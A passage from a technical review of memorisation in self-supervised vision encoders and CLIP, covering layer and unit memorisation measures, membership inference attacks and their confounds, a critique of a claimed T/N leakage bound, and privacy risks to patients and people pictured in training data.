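A better test would keep the most memorised images in the training set but use them for only the first 100 of 600 epochs, then compare the result with the same restriction on random images. The encoder could still learn general features from the restricted images but would have less chance to fit their details. If accuracy fell more when the most memorised images were restricted, that would be stronger evidence that memorisation itself helps.

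### Layers and units that memorise

Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, applied SSLMem to the output of each layer, with a different normalisation, and called the average across images LayerMem. In a small ResNet trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, LayerMem rose from 0.091 in the first layer to 0.308 in the eighth. Each layer added about 0.03, so memorisation built up gradually instead of appearing only in the last few layers. For the 50 most memorised of the 100 images tested, LayerMem rose from 0.144 to 0.817.

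Which images count as most memorised also depends on the layer. Of the 100 most memorised images in the seventh layer, 94 were also in the top 100 for the eighth, but the first and eighth layers shared only 16. In a small vision transformer trained as an MAE, the fully connected layers, which process each patch separately, added more memorisation than the attention layers, which combine information across patches. In the last block, the fully connected layers added 0.023 and the attention layers 0.009.

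The researchers then looked at units, which are single neurons or convolutional channels. UnitMem compares a unit's average response to the image that activates it most, μ_max, with its average response to all the others, μ_rest:

$$\text{UnitMem}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

If a unit's response is 9 for one image and averages 1 for the others, its UnitMem is 0.8. High-scoring units occurred throughout the encoders, even in the first layer. Most units in self-supervised encoders were more selective for individual images than for classes, while most units in the later layers of supervised models were more selective for classes.

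UnitMem has no reference encoder, so a high value does not establish memorisation, whereas a high score under the leave-one-out definition does. A unit that detects zebra stripes would have a high value if the sample contained only one zebra, even if the encoder had not trained on that photograph. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues found that training one unit further on a single image raised its UnitMem from 0.754 to 0.826. This shows that memorisation can raise the value, but does not rule out other causes.

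Over 800 epochs of SimCLR training, average UnitMem in the last layer rose fastest at the start and eventually levelled off. That differs from the late rise in the déjà vu score, perhaps because UnitMem also increases as units learn to detect ordinary but uncommon features.

Switching off the 10% of units with the highest UnitMem reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 70.4% to 49.2%, compared with 56.8% for random units and 62.6% for those with the lowest UnitMem. This test has the same problem as removing images, since a highly selective unit may matter because it detects something useful. Some low-scoring units may also have been nearly inactive, in which case switching them off would do little harm.

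### Wrong captions in CLIP

In CLIP models, less memorisation can come with better accuracy. *Captured by Captions* measures memorisation as how much better the representations of an image and its caption match in a model trained on the pair than in one that was not. The researchers trained CLIP for 100 epochs on 70,000 pairs from COCO, varied the training in several ways, and measured accuracy with a linear probe on ImageNet.

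| Training | Average memorisation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One caption per image | 0.438 | 63.1% |
| Five captions, used equally often | 0.423 | 64.9% |
| Small amount of noise in caption representations | 0.417 | 65.3% |
| Large amount of noise in caption representations | 0.504 | 51.9% |

The most memorised pairs often had vague or wrong captions, such as "I am unable to see an image above". When the researchers shuffled the captions of 500 images, average memorisation was 0.586 for those pairs and 0.440 for the correctly captioned ones.

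They also repeated the removal test. Removing up to about 100 of the most memorised COCO pairs improved accuracy sharply compared with removing random pairs. The advantage then shrank, and it became a disadvantage somewhere between 400 and 800 removed pairs. For another captioned dataset, this happened between 1,600 and 3,200 pairs. The researchers suggest that the first pairs removed mostly had bad captions, while later removals included atypical but useful examples.

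They tested this explanation with a supervised classifier after mislabelling 200 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy peaked when they removed about 200 of the most memorised images, as the explanation predicts. Removing the most memorised images still gave higher accuracy than removing random ones until about 3,200 had been removed, so the mislabelled images may not have been the only harmful ones.

*MultiMem* (Wang, Boenisch and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in models that also process sound and video. The most memorised examples were those whose text, sound and pictures were largely unrelated. Adding noise to these examples during training, or training further without them, reduced memorisation by up to 20% and improved accuracy.

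An encoder trained only on images uses no captions that could be wrong, so these results do not contradict the removal test with MAE. The two kinds of encoder may also memorise different images. *Captured by Captions* took 5,000 images and compared the 500 that CLIP's image encoder memorised most with the 500 that a DINO encoder memorised most. The two sets shared 47 images, and about 50 would be expected by chance.

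The CLIP experiments included one test of repetition. A model trained for one pass over 7 million YFCC pairs had an average memorisation of 0.425, slightly below the 0.438 for a model trained for 100 passes over 70,000 COCO pairs. This small gap does not show that repetition hardly matters, because the researchers rescaled the scores by the range within each dataset, which can hide a difference in absolute memorisation, and because many YFCC captions barely describe their images.

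### Random labels and rare classes

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) measured memorisation in supervised classifiers by giving each training image a second, random label and training a linear layer to predict it from the network's features. The random label is unrelated to the image's content, so the layer can succeed only if the features distinguish individual training images. The layer eventually predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs.

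The researchers then penalised the network for producing features that allowed this. On full ImageNet, the penalty reduced memorisation and raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, the penalty lowered test accuracy with both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, compared with about 1,300 in ImageNet.

Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation helps when a class has too few examples for the network to learn what its members have in common. When they trained on subsets of ImageNet, the penalty helped only if the subset contained a large share of the images. On a long-tailed version of ImageNet, a network trained with a strong penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images. Results for larger classes were mixed.

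Some of the harm on CIFAR-100 came from test images that nearly duplicate training images, because memorisation helps with those even if it is useless elsewhere. The penalty that produced the gain on ImageNet acted on the last layer, and memorisation increased in layers 2 to 6. When the researchers suppressed memorisation in every layer, test accuracy did not improve. Reducing memorisation in the final features can therefore help, but the experiment does not show that reducing it across the whole network does.

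Their measure barely correlated with Feldman's on individual CIFAR-100 images (0.08). Becker and colleagues argue that Feldman's score really measures how well the rest of the dataset predicts an image. If a network memorises two nearly identical photographs, removing one from the training set has little effect because the other remains, so both get low scores. SSLMem has the same limitation.

The conflicting results would be consistent if memorising an image helps only when what the model stores applies to later images and the model could not have learned the same thing from other training images. A wrong caption fails the first condition, and an ordinary photograph from a class with thousands of examples fails the second. A correctly labelled image from a rare class can meet both, as can many of the atypical images in the small, caption-free datasets that Wang, Kaleem and colleagues used.

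To test this, researchers could train MAE and DINO on the long-tailed version of ImageNet with some corrupted images added, saving the encoders at several points during training. They would need to use the same memorisation measure throughout and report accuracy separately for rare and common classes. Continued training on rare images should improve accuracy mainly for rare classes, and removing the corrupted images should reduce memorisation without lowering accuracy.

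## CLIP models on up to 400 million pairs: repetition against dataset size

Most experiments on memorisation in vision encoders use small datasets and hundreds of epochs, whereas CLIP models usually train on hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs for a few dozen epochs. Gomez tested whether membership attacks still work at that scale. After 32 epochs, a simple attack had an AUC of 94.1% against a model trained on 4 million pairs, but only 51.1% against one trained on 400 million. Gomez explains the drop with a formula in which the gap between members and non-members depends on the number of epochs divided by the number of pairs. The results support the claim that models trained on larger datasets leak less membership information, but Gomez never varied the number of epochs, and the proof of the formula assumes a kind of training that CLIP does not use. Experiments on language models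 give more direct evidence about repetition.

### Attacks that detected the dataset

CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that a photograph and its caption get similar representations. The simplest attack labels a pair as a member of the training set if the cosine similarity between its two representations is above a cut-off. Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Membership Inference Attacks Against Large Scale Multi Modal Models*, reported that a simple baseline was over 75% accurate. They also designed a stronger attack for someone who has some known non-members, such as photographs published after the model's release. The attacker uses similarity scores to pick likely members from a larger collection, then trains a classifier to tell them from the known non-members.

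Gomez repeated this kind of test on CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million pairs from the web. The non-members came from three other captioned datasets. The stronger attack had an AUC of 92% to 94%, depending on model size. However, a program that only counted the words in each caption, without using CLIP, had an AUC of 98.4% and found 96% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%. It had learned from labelled examples which words were typical of each dataset, and the attacks on CLIP may have benefited from the same differences.

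Monte Carlo dropout did even better against the largest model, with an AUC of up to 99.5%. It runs each pair through the model 50 times, switching off a random 20% of the units each time, and averages the similarities. Researchers normally use it to detect data that differ from a model's training data, so one would expect such a high AUC if the test mainly detected which collection a pair came from.

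Tests of chatbots that accept images have had the same flaw. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues, 2025) examined an older benchmark whose non-members are Flickr photographs collected after the models' training. A simple classifier given only DINOv2's representations of the images separated members from non-members with an AUC of 94.9%. *DistractMIA* (2026) still uses the benchmark to test a new attack, alongside a second set whose non-members are generated pictures that resemble the members.

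Matching members and non-members on one property can remove part of the problem. *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* (2026) describes an attack on the image generator Stable Diffusion, using non-members from a later web crawl. The attack's AUC was 61.1% against all the non-members, but 57.1% against a subset whose images and captions matched each other about as well as the members' did. The attack could also tell this subset from the discarded non-members, with an AUC of 63.5%. Since neither group contained members, the attack's score is clearly responding to something other than membership.

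### A matched test on 400 million pairs

To get comparable groups of members and non-members, Gomez trained new CLIP models on CommonPool, a public collection of web images and captions stored in shuffled files of about 10,000 pairs each. Gomez set aside 26 files as non-members before training on 40,000 others, then chose 26 of the training files as members. Both groups went through the same filtering, resizing and face blurring. The resulting model and OpenAI's original CLIP both averaged 56.3% on 38 tasks, so poor training cannot explain weak attacks.

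The table compares models of the same size, each trained on about 400 million pairs. The first two columns give results for the mismatched test, and the next two give results for the matched test.

| Attack | AUC, mismatched | TPR at 1% FPR, mismatched | AUC, matched | TPR at 1% FPR, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption words only, no model | 98.4% | 96.0% | 50.1% | 0.98% |
| Image-caption similarity | 75.9% | 7.6% | 51.1% | 1.07% |
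| Similarity over augmented images | 79.0% | 9.2% | 51.3% | 1.00% |
| Classifier trained on likely members | 93.5% | 73.8% | 50.1% | 0.88% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 98.3% | 90.3% | 52.6% | 0.60% |
| Loss and gradient | 88.8% | 83.7% | 53.5% | 1.75% |

The caption-word program fell to chance, which is good evidence that the matching worked, at least for the text. The attacks on CLIP fell almost as far. The two columns come from different models and training sets, so the drop is not an exact measure of the effect of matching, but the caption-word result leaves little doubt that matching was the main cause.

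Gomez designed the loss-and-gradient attack, which was the most successful in the matched test. It calculates each pair's contrastive loss and the length of the gradient, which measures how strongly that loss pushes the pair's representations to change. Both should be small for members, because a pair that already matches well needs little further adjustment. The attacker again starts with known non-members, picks likely members and trains a classifier. At the strict cut-off, the attack found 1.75% of members while mislabelling 1% of non-members. If the two groups are equally common, about 64% of the pairs it labels as members are members.

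Gomez's claim that this was the only attack that clearly beat guessing seems too strong. That attack's AUC had a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points. If the margins for the other attacks were similar, the AUCs of 51.1%, 51.3% and 52.6% were also above chance, though by too little to be of much use to an attacker. The model trained on 400 million pairs therefore probably still had a small member gap.

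Miyamoto and colleagues also found little signal after reducing the differences between the groups. They built a chatbot around a CLIP-type encoder trained on about 2.3 billion pairs and tried ten attacks, whose AUCs ranged from 40.7% to 52.7%. With 1,000 images in each group, 40.7% is too far below 50% to be due to chance. The DINOv2 classifier still separated the groups in that part of the test with an AUC of 58.3%, so some difference between the datasets probably remained. The attacks also used the chatbot's text predictions instead of the encoder's output, so their failure is weak evidence of how much the encoder had memorised.

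### The claimed limit of T/N

To explain the weak results at 400 million pairs, Gomez derives an upper limit on the member gap in cosine similarity, written as Δ:

$$\Delta \leq \frac{2\eta T L}{\tau N}$$

Here T is the number of epochs, N the number of training pairs, η the learning rate and τ the constant in the contrastive loss. L is the maximum rate at which a pair's similarity can change with the model's weights. If the gap stays close to its upper limit, it is proportional to the number of epochs and inversely proportional to the number of pairs.

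The proof assumes that the model updates its weights once per epoch, using all N pairs. Each update is an average over those pairs, so the contribution of any one pair is at most proportional to 1/N per epoch and to T/N over T epochs. Because L limits how much a change in the weights can alter the similarity, a small contribution should produce only a small gap.

CLIP instead updates its weights after every batch of 8,192 pairs, or about 490 times per epoch with 4 million pairs and 49,000 times with 400 million. Each pair appears in one batch per epoch and makes up 1/8,192 of that batch's update, whatever the size of the dataset. With batches of size B, the limit on a pair's direct effect on the weights is therefore proportional to T/B, not T/N. For the largest model, that limit is about 49,000 times higher than the one in the proof.

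Gomez acknowledges that real training uses batches, but argues that an epoch of them has the same expected effect as one update on the full dataset, up to a constant. For that to be true, the learning rate would have to be much lower. If it stays the same, N/B small updates in a similar direction move the weights about N/B times as far as one full-dataset update. This factor is not a constant, because it grows with N, and it cancels the 1/N in the formula.

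The proof also treats the limit on one pair's contribution as a limit on how far training moves the weights in total, although all N pairs contribute to that movement. It assumes that training leaves the similarity of unseen pairs unchanged, but CLIP can recognise new photographs only because training raises the similarity between unseen images and suitable captions. A sound proof would compare two training runs, one with the pair and one without it, and track how later updates enlarge or erase the difference between them.

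### How fast the gap falls

Gomez also measured the drop independently of the proof, by training three models with the same settings on 4 million, 40 million and 400 million pairs and testing them on the same members and non-members. Keeping the test pairs fixed avoids a weakness of the ImageNet experiments with PartCrop, where the test images changed with the size of the training set. The average gap in similarity fell almost exactly in proportion to 1/N, with a slope of 0.99 on logarithmic axes.

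The AUCs can be used to check this. Gomez assumes that the similarities of members and non-members follow bell curves with the same spread, σ. In that case

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The fraction in brackets is a standardised gap, and it can be worked out from each AUC. The last two columns below are calculated in this way and do not appear in the paper.

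| Training pairs | AUC | Implied standardised gap | Fall from the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 94.1% | 1.56 | |
| 40 million | 62.5% | 0.32 | about fivefold |
| 400 million | 51.1% | 0.03 | about elevenfold |

The first tenfold increase in data reduced the standardised gap only about fivefold. The gap itself could still have fallen tenfold if the spread of similarities was about twice as large in the smallest model as in the middle one. However, Gomez used the middle model's spread to predict all three AUCs and says the predictions pass through the measured values. With that spread, a gap ten times the middle model's would give an AUC of about 99.9% at 4 million pairs, almost six points above the measured 94.1%.

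The second step is too uncertain to test the formula closely. A margin of 0.6 points around 51.1% would be consistent with anything from a 7-fold to a 25-fold fall. The three AUCs show that leakage fell with more data, but they don't establish that T/N predicts attack success.

The model's size may explain the weak signal at 400 million pairs, because all three models had the same number of weights. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that with duplicates removed and the model's size fixed, membership attacks on language models became less successful as the dataset grew. Above a certain dataset size, the attacks failed for the average example. Too little training is not a plausible reason for the weak signal, since the model trained on 400 million pairs made a hundred times as many updates as the one trained on 4 million, both over 32 epochs.

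Later updates may also erase what a model learned from an individual pair. Between two passes over the same photograph, the CLIP model trained on the smallest dataset makes about 490 updates, and the one trained on the largest makes about 49,000. A larger dataset is more likely to contain photographs similar to one left out of training, and the model can learn most of the same things from those. The CLIP experiment cannot separate these explanations.

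Results vary more across other vision encoders. In CLIP models tested with captions, memorisation also fell as the training set grew. But VICReg's déjà vu score stayed flat between 100,000 and 500,000 images, and MoCo's detectable leakage rose with the share of ImageNet used for training. A gap proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of training images, does not fit the VICReg or MoCo results.

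The experiment does not test the effect of T, because every model trained for 32 epochs. Under the formula, a model trained on 40 million pairs for 320 epochs should leak about as much as one trained on 4 million pairs for 32 epochs, which a further run could check. If limited capacity mainly protects individual pairs, the longer run could leak much less.

### Two passes over half the text

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained one language model with 44 million parameters for one pass over a set of web texts, and another of the same size for two passes over half of them. Both models processed the same total number of tokens (words and word fragments). A membership inference attack had an AUC of 62.0% against the first model and 74.4% against the second.

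The attack, which Carlini and colleagues developed for image classifiers, used 128 reference models, about half of which were trained on any given text. Members and non-members were drawn at random from the same pool, so a difference in their sources cannot explain the result.

Training twice on half the texts changes both the number of passes and the size of the dataset. The AUC after the first pass, which helps separate the two effects, was 62.8%, barely higher than the 62.0% for one pass over the full set. Nearly all the increase therefore came during the second pass. Some of it could be due to the falling learning rate, since the model was only halfway through its training schedule after the first pass.

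The change was smaller than a strict T/N rule would suggest, since halving the dataset and doubling the passes raises T/N fourfold. If the attack's scores followed bell curves with equal spread, AUCs of 62.0% and 74.4% would correspond to standardised gaps of about 0.31 and 0.66, only slightly more than double. The conversion is rough, and Gomez derived the formula for similarities in CLIP, not losses in language models, but the comparison gives no reason to expect the same rule to hold for text.

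Hayes and colleagues also trained a model with 140 million parameters for several epochs on two datasets of different sizes.

| Training texts | AUC after 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 3 epochs | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 524,000 | 60.4% | 86.4% | 94.4% | close to 100% after 13 epochs |
| About 7 million | 57.3% | not stated | not stated | 79.7% after 10 epochs |

Repetition had a much stronger effect on the smaller dataset. After one epoch, the AUCs for the two datasets were only about three points apart, but three epochs on the smaller dataset made members far easier to detect than ten on the larger one. This suggests that a number of epochs that is safe for one dataset may be too many for another.

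In the same figures, a higher T/N does not always come with a higher AUC. One epoch on 524,000 texts and ten epochs on 7 million have fairly similar ratios, about 1.9 and 1.4 per million texts, but their AUCs were 60.4% and 79.7%. After one epoch, the first run had made only about 4,000 updates, compared with about 550,000 for the second, and its learning rate was still high. The ratio can be informative only once a model has learned enough for members and non-members to differ.

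A further test supports this explanation. When the 140-million-parameter model made one pass over datasets of 50,000 to 10 million texts, the AUC was highest, at 75.3%, for about 1 million texts and below 70% for very small and very large sets. One pass over 50,000 texts takes about 400 updates, which may be too few for the model to retain much about any of them.

In the run on half the texts, the second pass made the average text easier to detect, but it did not improve the attacker's most confident identifications. At very low false-positive rates, the attack found no more members than after the first pass, and at some cut-offs it found fewer. Hayes and colleagues saw a similar pattern over ten epochs, so an increase in AUC does not guarantee that every kind of attack benefits from longer training.

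### Earlier results and copies within one dataset

In an earlier study, *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) also held the total number of tokens fixed, but used simpler attacks. They attacked models with 2.8 billion parameters, each trained on 55 billion tokens in total. Some models were trained for one epoch, and others for up to 14 epochs on less text. The AUC rose roughly in line with the number of epochs.

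Their results for another model, SILO, were less consistent. They attacked versions saved during a single training run, so the amount of training increased with the number of passes. For posts from the website Hacker News, the AUC first rose, then levelled off or fell. For a collection of mathematics problems, it fell with more passes. Duan and colleagues point out that both sources made up only a small part of the training data, and suggest that fitting larger sources may have made the model fit these two less well. They also suspect that mathematics problems are hard to memorise individually because they consist largely of digits and symbols. The attacks may also have missed some memorisation, since most did little better than guessing on models trained for about one epoch.

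Examples can also be repeated by copying them within a dataset. This makes it possible to study the number of exposures separately from dataset size, because one training run can include some texts once and others many times. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an experiment that inserted secret sequences into a language model's training data and found that leakage depended on how often each was included. All the sequences went into the same model, so differences in total training or dataset size could not have caused the differences in leakage.

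A simple attack may need far more copies to detect ordinary web text. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) uses searchable versions of two training collections to count how often particular sentences occur. An attack based on the model's loss detected sentences with 1,000 copies no better than those with one, but it improved above 1,000. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the AUC was 60% for ordinary sentences and 83% for famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies. This contrasts with the effect of one additional epoch in the experiment by Hayes and colleagues, perhaps because they used reference models, although the models and datasets also differed.

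### A number in the corner of a photograph

In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) report the closest experiment with images. They trained a model to name 100 fictional people from generated photographs. Each photograph also displayed the person's "favourite number", a random three-digit number unrelated to the task. They then tested whether the model had linked the number to the person.

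For each test photograph, they calculated the model's loss once with the correct number and once with the number of someone else in the training set. A lower loss with the correct number would show that the link between the person and the number affected the model's answer. The comparison is unusually well matched because the photograph stays the same and both numbers occurred in training, so only that link differs. The AUC started near 50% and rose steadily to about 70% after 100 epochs.

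Attempts to extract the numbers directly from the model almost always failed. The effect of repetition was visible in the loss but was too weak, or in the wrong form, to appear in the model's answers.

Wen and colleagues also compared repeating one photograph of each person with using a new photograph of the same person every epoch. With a single photograph, the model became worse at naming people in new pictures after about 25 epochs. With new photographs, accuracy rose to a high level without the early decline. The number of epochs was the same in both cases, so the decline came from repeating images, not from longer training alone.

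These results come from fine-tuning Gemma 3, an already trained model, on a tiny dataset by training a small set of added weights. The model also had to learn each person's name, whereas self-supervised pre-training has no such target. The experiment therefore supports a link between repetition and memorisation of visual details, but it cannot show how many epochs would produce the same effect in an encoder trained from scratch.

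### What carries over to vision encoders

The language-model results make it more likely that repetition itself causes part of the rise in leakage seen in vision encoders. Li and colleagues' epoch experiment on masked autoencoders could not separate repetition from total training, but in language models, leakage rose with repetition even when total training stayed fixed. Masked autoencoders might respond the same way, but nobody has yet run the equivalent membership test on them.

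The number of passes does not transfer directly between vision and language models. A language model usually trains on exactly the same text in every epoch, so another pass should reinforce the text's details more than another pass over a photograph with a new crop or mask would reinforce the photograph's. In CLIP training, only the captions repeat exactly, which may be why masking them reduced memorisation so much in the experiments by Jayaraman and colleagues.

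Exact copies may also affect image and text models differently. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) tests whether an attacker can detect one more copy of an example when a model has already trained on similar or identical ones. For a language model that had trained on eight exact copies of a passage, the attacker's advantage in detecting a ninth was 0.74. For images with faithful copies, the advantage was only 0.03. Further copies of a photograph may therefore add little to leakage once a model has trained on several. This cannot hold for every encoder and attack, since leakage from masked autoencoders kept rising between 100 and 500 epochs.

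Weak results against CLIP also depend on the strength of the attack. None of the attacks in the matched test used reference models trained with and without each pair. *CheckMIABench* (2026) reports that no attack it tested was significantly better than guessing on language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters trained for a single epoch. With 128 reference models, however, Hayes and colleagues reached an AUC of 68.3% on a 140-million-parameter language model after one epoch. A similar attack might find more in CLIP, but Gomez needed about 70 hours on 128 high-end processors to train the largest model, so training 128 reference models of that size would take more than a million processor-hours.

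T/N can also mislead when training repeats some images far more often than others, as DINOv3's did with ImageNet. T/N averages over the combined dataset, so it would be low and hide that repetition. If each image's own repetition count matters, as it did for the sequences inserted into a language model, the ImageNet photographs could be much easier to detect than the size of the whole training set suggests.

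## What the gap reveals about people whose images were used

Learning that someone's scan was in a training set can reveal a diagnosis or almost nothing, depending on whose scans the developers collected. If a cancer clinic trains an encoder only on its own patients' scans, anyone who detects a scan in the training set learns that the person attended the clinic, and probably why. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) gives an early example, in which knowing that a patient's record was used to train a model for a disease can reveal that the patient has it. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) add the real case of a model that predicts from blood tests whether cancer immunotherapy will work, where everyone in the training set had cancer. They say that membership may be harmless when the training set covers the general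 population.

Membership reveals even less about a photograph that is already public. The attacker needs a copy to run the test, and if she found it on the web, a positive result means only that the developer's crawler found it too. That result may still matter to a photographer who never gave permission for the image to be used.

An attacker who tests private records must already know a good deal about the patient, so *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that detecting membership does not by itself indicate a privacy risk. In its test of a health-record model, even 1,024 tokens of a patient's history did not clearly separate members from non-members. The information an attacker can gain is about the group, such as where its members went for treatment.

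### From membership to a reconstructed image

Membership is the mildest of four possible disclosures.

| What the attacker learns | Evidence for image encoders | Must the image be in the training set? |
|---|---|---|
| The image was in the training set | Strong for small datasets, weak for very large ones | Yes |
| A hidden attribute, such as the patient's sex | Strong | Not always |
| Whose image it is | Strong, if the attacker has other images of the person or a list of names | No |
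| The image itself | Partial, and only with a decoder or image generator | Yes, if the missing details come from memory |

An encoder can reveal a person's attributes without revealing whether their image was used in training, even though the first disclosure is more serious. When VICReg linked a patch of water to a black swan, the attribute came from memorising that photograph. But an encoder can also reveal an attribute because the image contains it. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* trained a linear classifier to predict sex, age and race from a frozen self-supervised encoder's representations of chest X-rays. On 480 X-rays, the representations revealed more about these attributes than three experienced radiologists could tell from the images. This can happen to patients whose X-rays were not in the training set, so the member gap cannot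 measure it.

There is much less evidence that training images can be reconstructed from encoders, because encoders output numbers instead of pictures. The closest examples, the dog's black hair and the generated pictures of hidden objects, both started from part of a training photograph. Models that output images can reproduce far more of their training data. *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* reports that medical image generators memorised about 37% of patient data and that about 69% of their synthetic images were copies. Overtraining could increase this memorisation, but the figures do not apply to encoders.

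### What a positive test means

Gomez's best attack on a CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs found 1.75% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. To find out what a positive result means for one image, multiply the odds of membership before the test by the ratio of these rates:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose the attacker tests a million images, of which 1,000 are members. She flags about 18 members and 9,990 non-members. A flagged image then has about a 0.175% chance of being a member, up from 0.1% before the test, so she would almost always be wrong to accuse the developer of using it. The chance was 64% when half of the tested images were members.

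A real attacker rarely starts with even odds that an image was used in training, though she might if a hospital had said it used a random half of its archive. If the initial chance were 1 in 1,000, she would need a true-positive rate about 1,000 times the false-positive rate, such as 10% against 0.01%, just to reach even odds for an image her test flagged.

A few people can also be badly exposed even when average rates are low, as in the two hypothetical attacks that Carlini and colleagues compared. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) likewise argues that average results do not support conclusions about the risk to an individual record.

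Knolle and colleagues measured the risk to individual patients. For each of seven medical datasets, they trained 200 diagnostic models on random halves of the patients. For each record, they compared the confidence of models trained on that patient's data with the confidence of models trained without it. A patient's risk score was the highest AUC among their records. Attacks that were close to guessing on average were almost perfect against a few patients.

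The share of patients exposed varied widely with the model and the image size. On a set of skin photographs, no patient had an AUC of 95% or more with the smallest network. With a vision transformer, about 1 in 1,000 patients did when images were 64 pixels wide, and 1 in 10 when they were 128 pixels wide. Larger networks generally exposed more patients, but this last increase came from larger images with the same type of network.

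Unusual patients were often the most exposed. In a mammography dataset, findings suspicious for cancer were nearly 13 times as common among the most vulnerable 1% of records as in the dataset overall, although the models learned to predict only breast density. This fits the long-tail argument, since a network can learn little about a rare image from other images.

These models were supervised classifiers, and the attack used their confidence in the correct label. Self-supervised encoders do not output this confidence, so the shares of exposed patients do not apply to them. But encoders' memorisation scores also vary widely between images, so reporting only an average attack result could hide the same problem.

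### Patients' scans

The clearest recent evidence about medical encoders concerns patient identity. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) imagined a hospital that releases representations of brain scans instead of the scans themselves. An attacker who has other scans of some of the same patients, perhaps from another clinic, passes them through the same public encoder and looks for the closest match to each released representation.

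The researchers tested this on two collections of people who returned for repeated scans, OASIS-2 with 150 people and MIRIAD with 69. In MIRIAD, they excluded repeat scans from the same session because these would have made matching too easy. They also trained a classifier to predict each person's recorded sex from the representations, using different people for training and testing. Sex accuracy in the table gives equal weight to women and men, so guessing would score 50%.

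| Encoder | Pre-training images | Correct person, OASIS-2 | Correct person, MIRIAD | Sex, OASIS-2 | Sex, MIRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | Brain scans | 92.1% | 99.4% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | Brain scans | 66.5% | 97.1% | 70.1% | 77.9% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | Brain scans | 57.6% | 97.3% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| DINO | Ordinary photographs | 82.4% | 97.5% | 78.9% | 87.2% |
| SAM-Med3D | Various medical scans | 13.9% | 77.5% | 86.3% | 88.5% |

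A random guess would find the correct person less than 2% of the time. None of the five encoders had trained on these collections, and DINO had not trained on any medical images, so memorisation of the scans cannot explain the matches. Fifteen ordinary measurements of brain anatomy identified 75.0% of the OASIS-2 scans and 99.9% of the MIRIAD scans, which suggests that the encoders preserve differences that make each brain recognisable.

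Matching would be harder in a hospital with thousands of patients. MIRIAD also makes matching easier because it has up to 12 scans per person, some taken only two weeks apart. Even so, the results are good evidence that replacing scans with representations does not make the data anonymous. Bajar and colleagues cite 2026 guidelines from the European Data Protection Board under which anonymous data must not allow anyone to single out a record, link records or infer information about a person. The ranking of encoders also depends on which information is disclosed, as AnatCL was the worst at hiding identity but the best at hiding sex.

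Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* that critics have questioned an earlier claim that general-purpose encoders can identify patients from eye scans, because near-duplicate images could explain the result. The team trained an encoder specifically to recognise eyes, and it ranked the correct eye first in 97.2% of searches among 4,440 eyes from UK Biobank, a large health study. Each eye had one image from each of two visits, so duplicates from a single visit cannot explain this result. It shows that retinas are identifiable, but not that an encoder trained for another purpose would identify them as accurately.

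The recognisability of medical images also complicates membership tests. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) found that two encoders for microscope slides revealed the patient and the hospital far above chance. Wang and colleagues used non-members from other datasets. They defend this by arguing that being able to tell that a heart recording comes from an institution that supplied training data is already a privacy risk. That is reasonable, but recognising the institution does not show whether a particular patient's recordings were used for training.

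Memorisation can also harm patients when nobody attacks the model. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained diagnostic models on patients' old records and tested them on the same patients' later ones. For each patient, they compared 100 models trained with the old records and 100 trained without them. Some predicted probabilities differed by more than 70 percentage points. When they assigned the models to groups at random instead, they found no significant differences.

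Training on a patient's old records pulled the models' predictions towards that patient's earlier state of health, so they were more likely to miss a new condition when the patient came back. The effect weakened with time but could last more than 25 years. These models were also supervised, trained to link each record to a diagnosis. Someone would have to repeat the comparison with a self-supervised encoder to find out whether longer pre-training causes the same problem.

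### Names and faces in CLIP

An attacker can use CLIP to infer that a person was in its training set without having any of the training photographs. In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) start with a person's name and several photographs of them. They have CLIP match each photograph to one of many names, and repeat this with differently worded captions. For each wording, they take the name CLIP picks for most of the photographs. If that name is correct for enough of the wordings, they conclude that the person was in the training data.

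With 1,000 candidate names, a model that had never learned the connection would guess correctly about once in 1,000 tries. Such a model might do better, because a name can hint at someone's sex or background. The researchers report very high accuracy, including for a model trained on 2.8 million pairs in which each person appeared only 75 times. They also give examples from a model trained on 400 million pairs, a scale at which Gomez could barely detect individual pairs.

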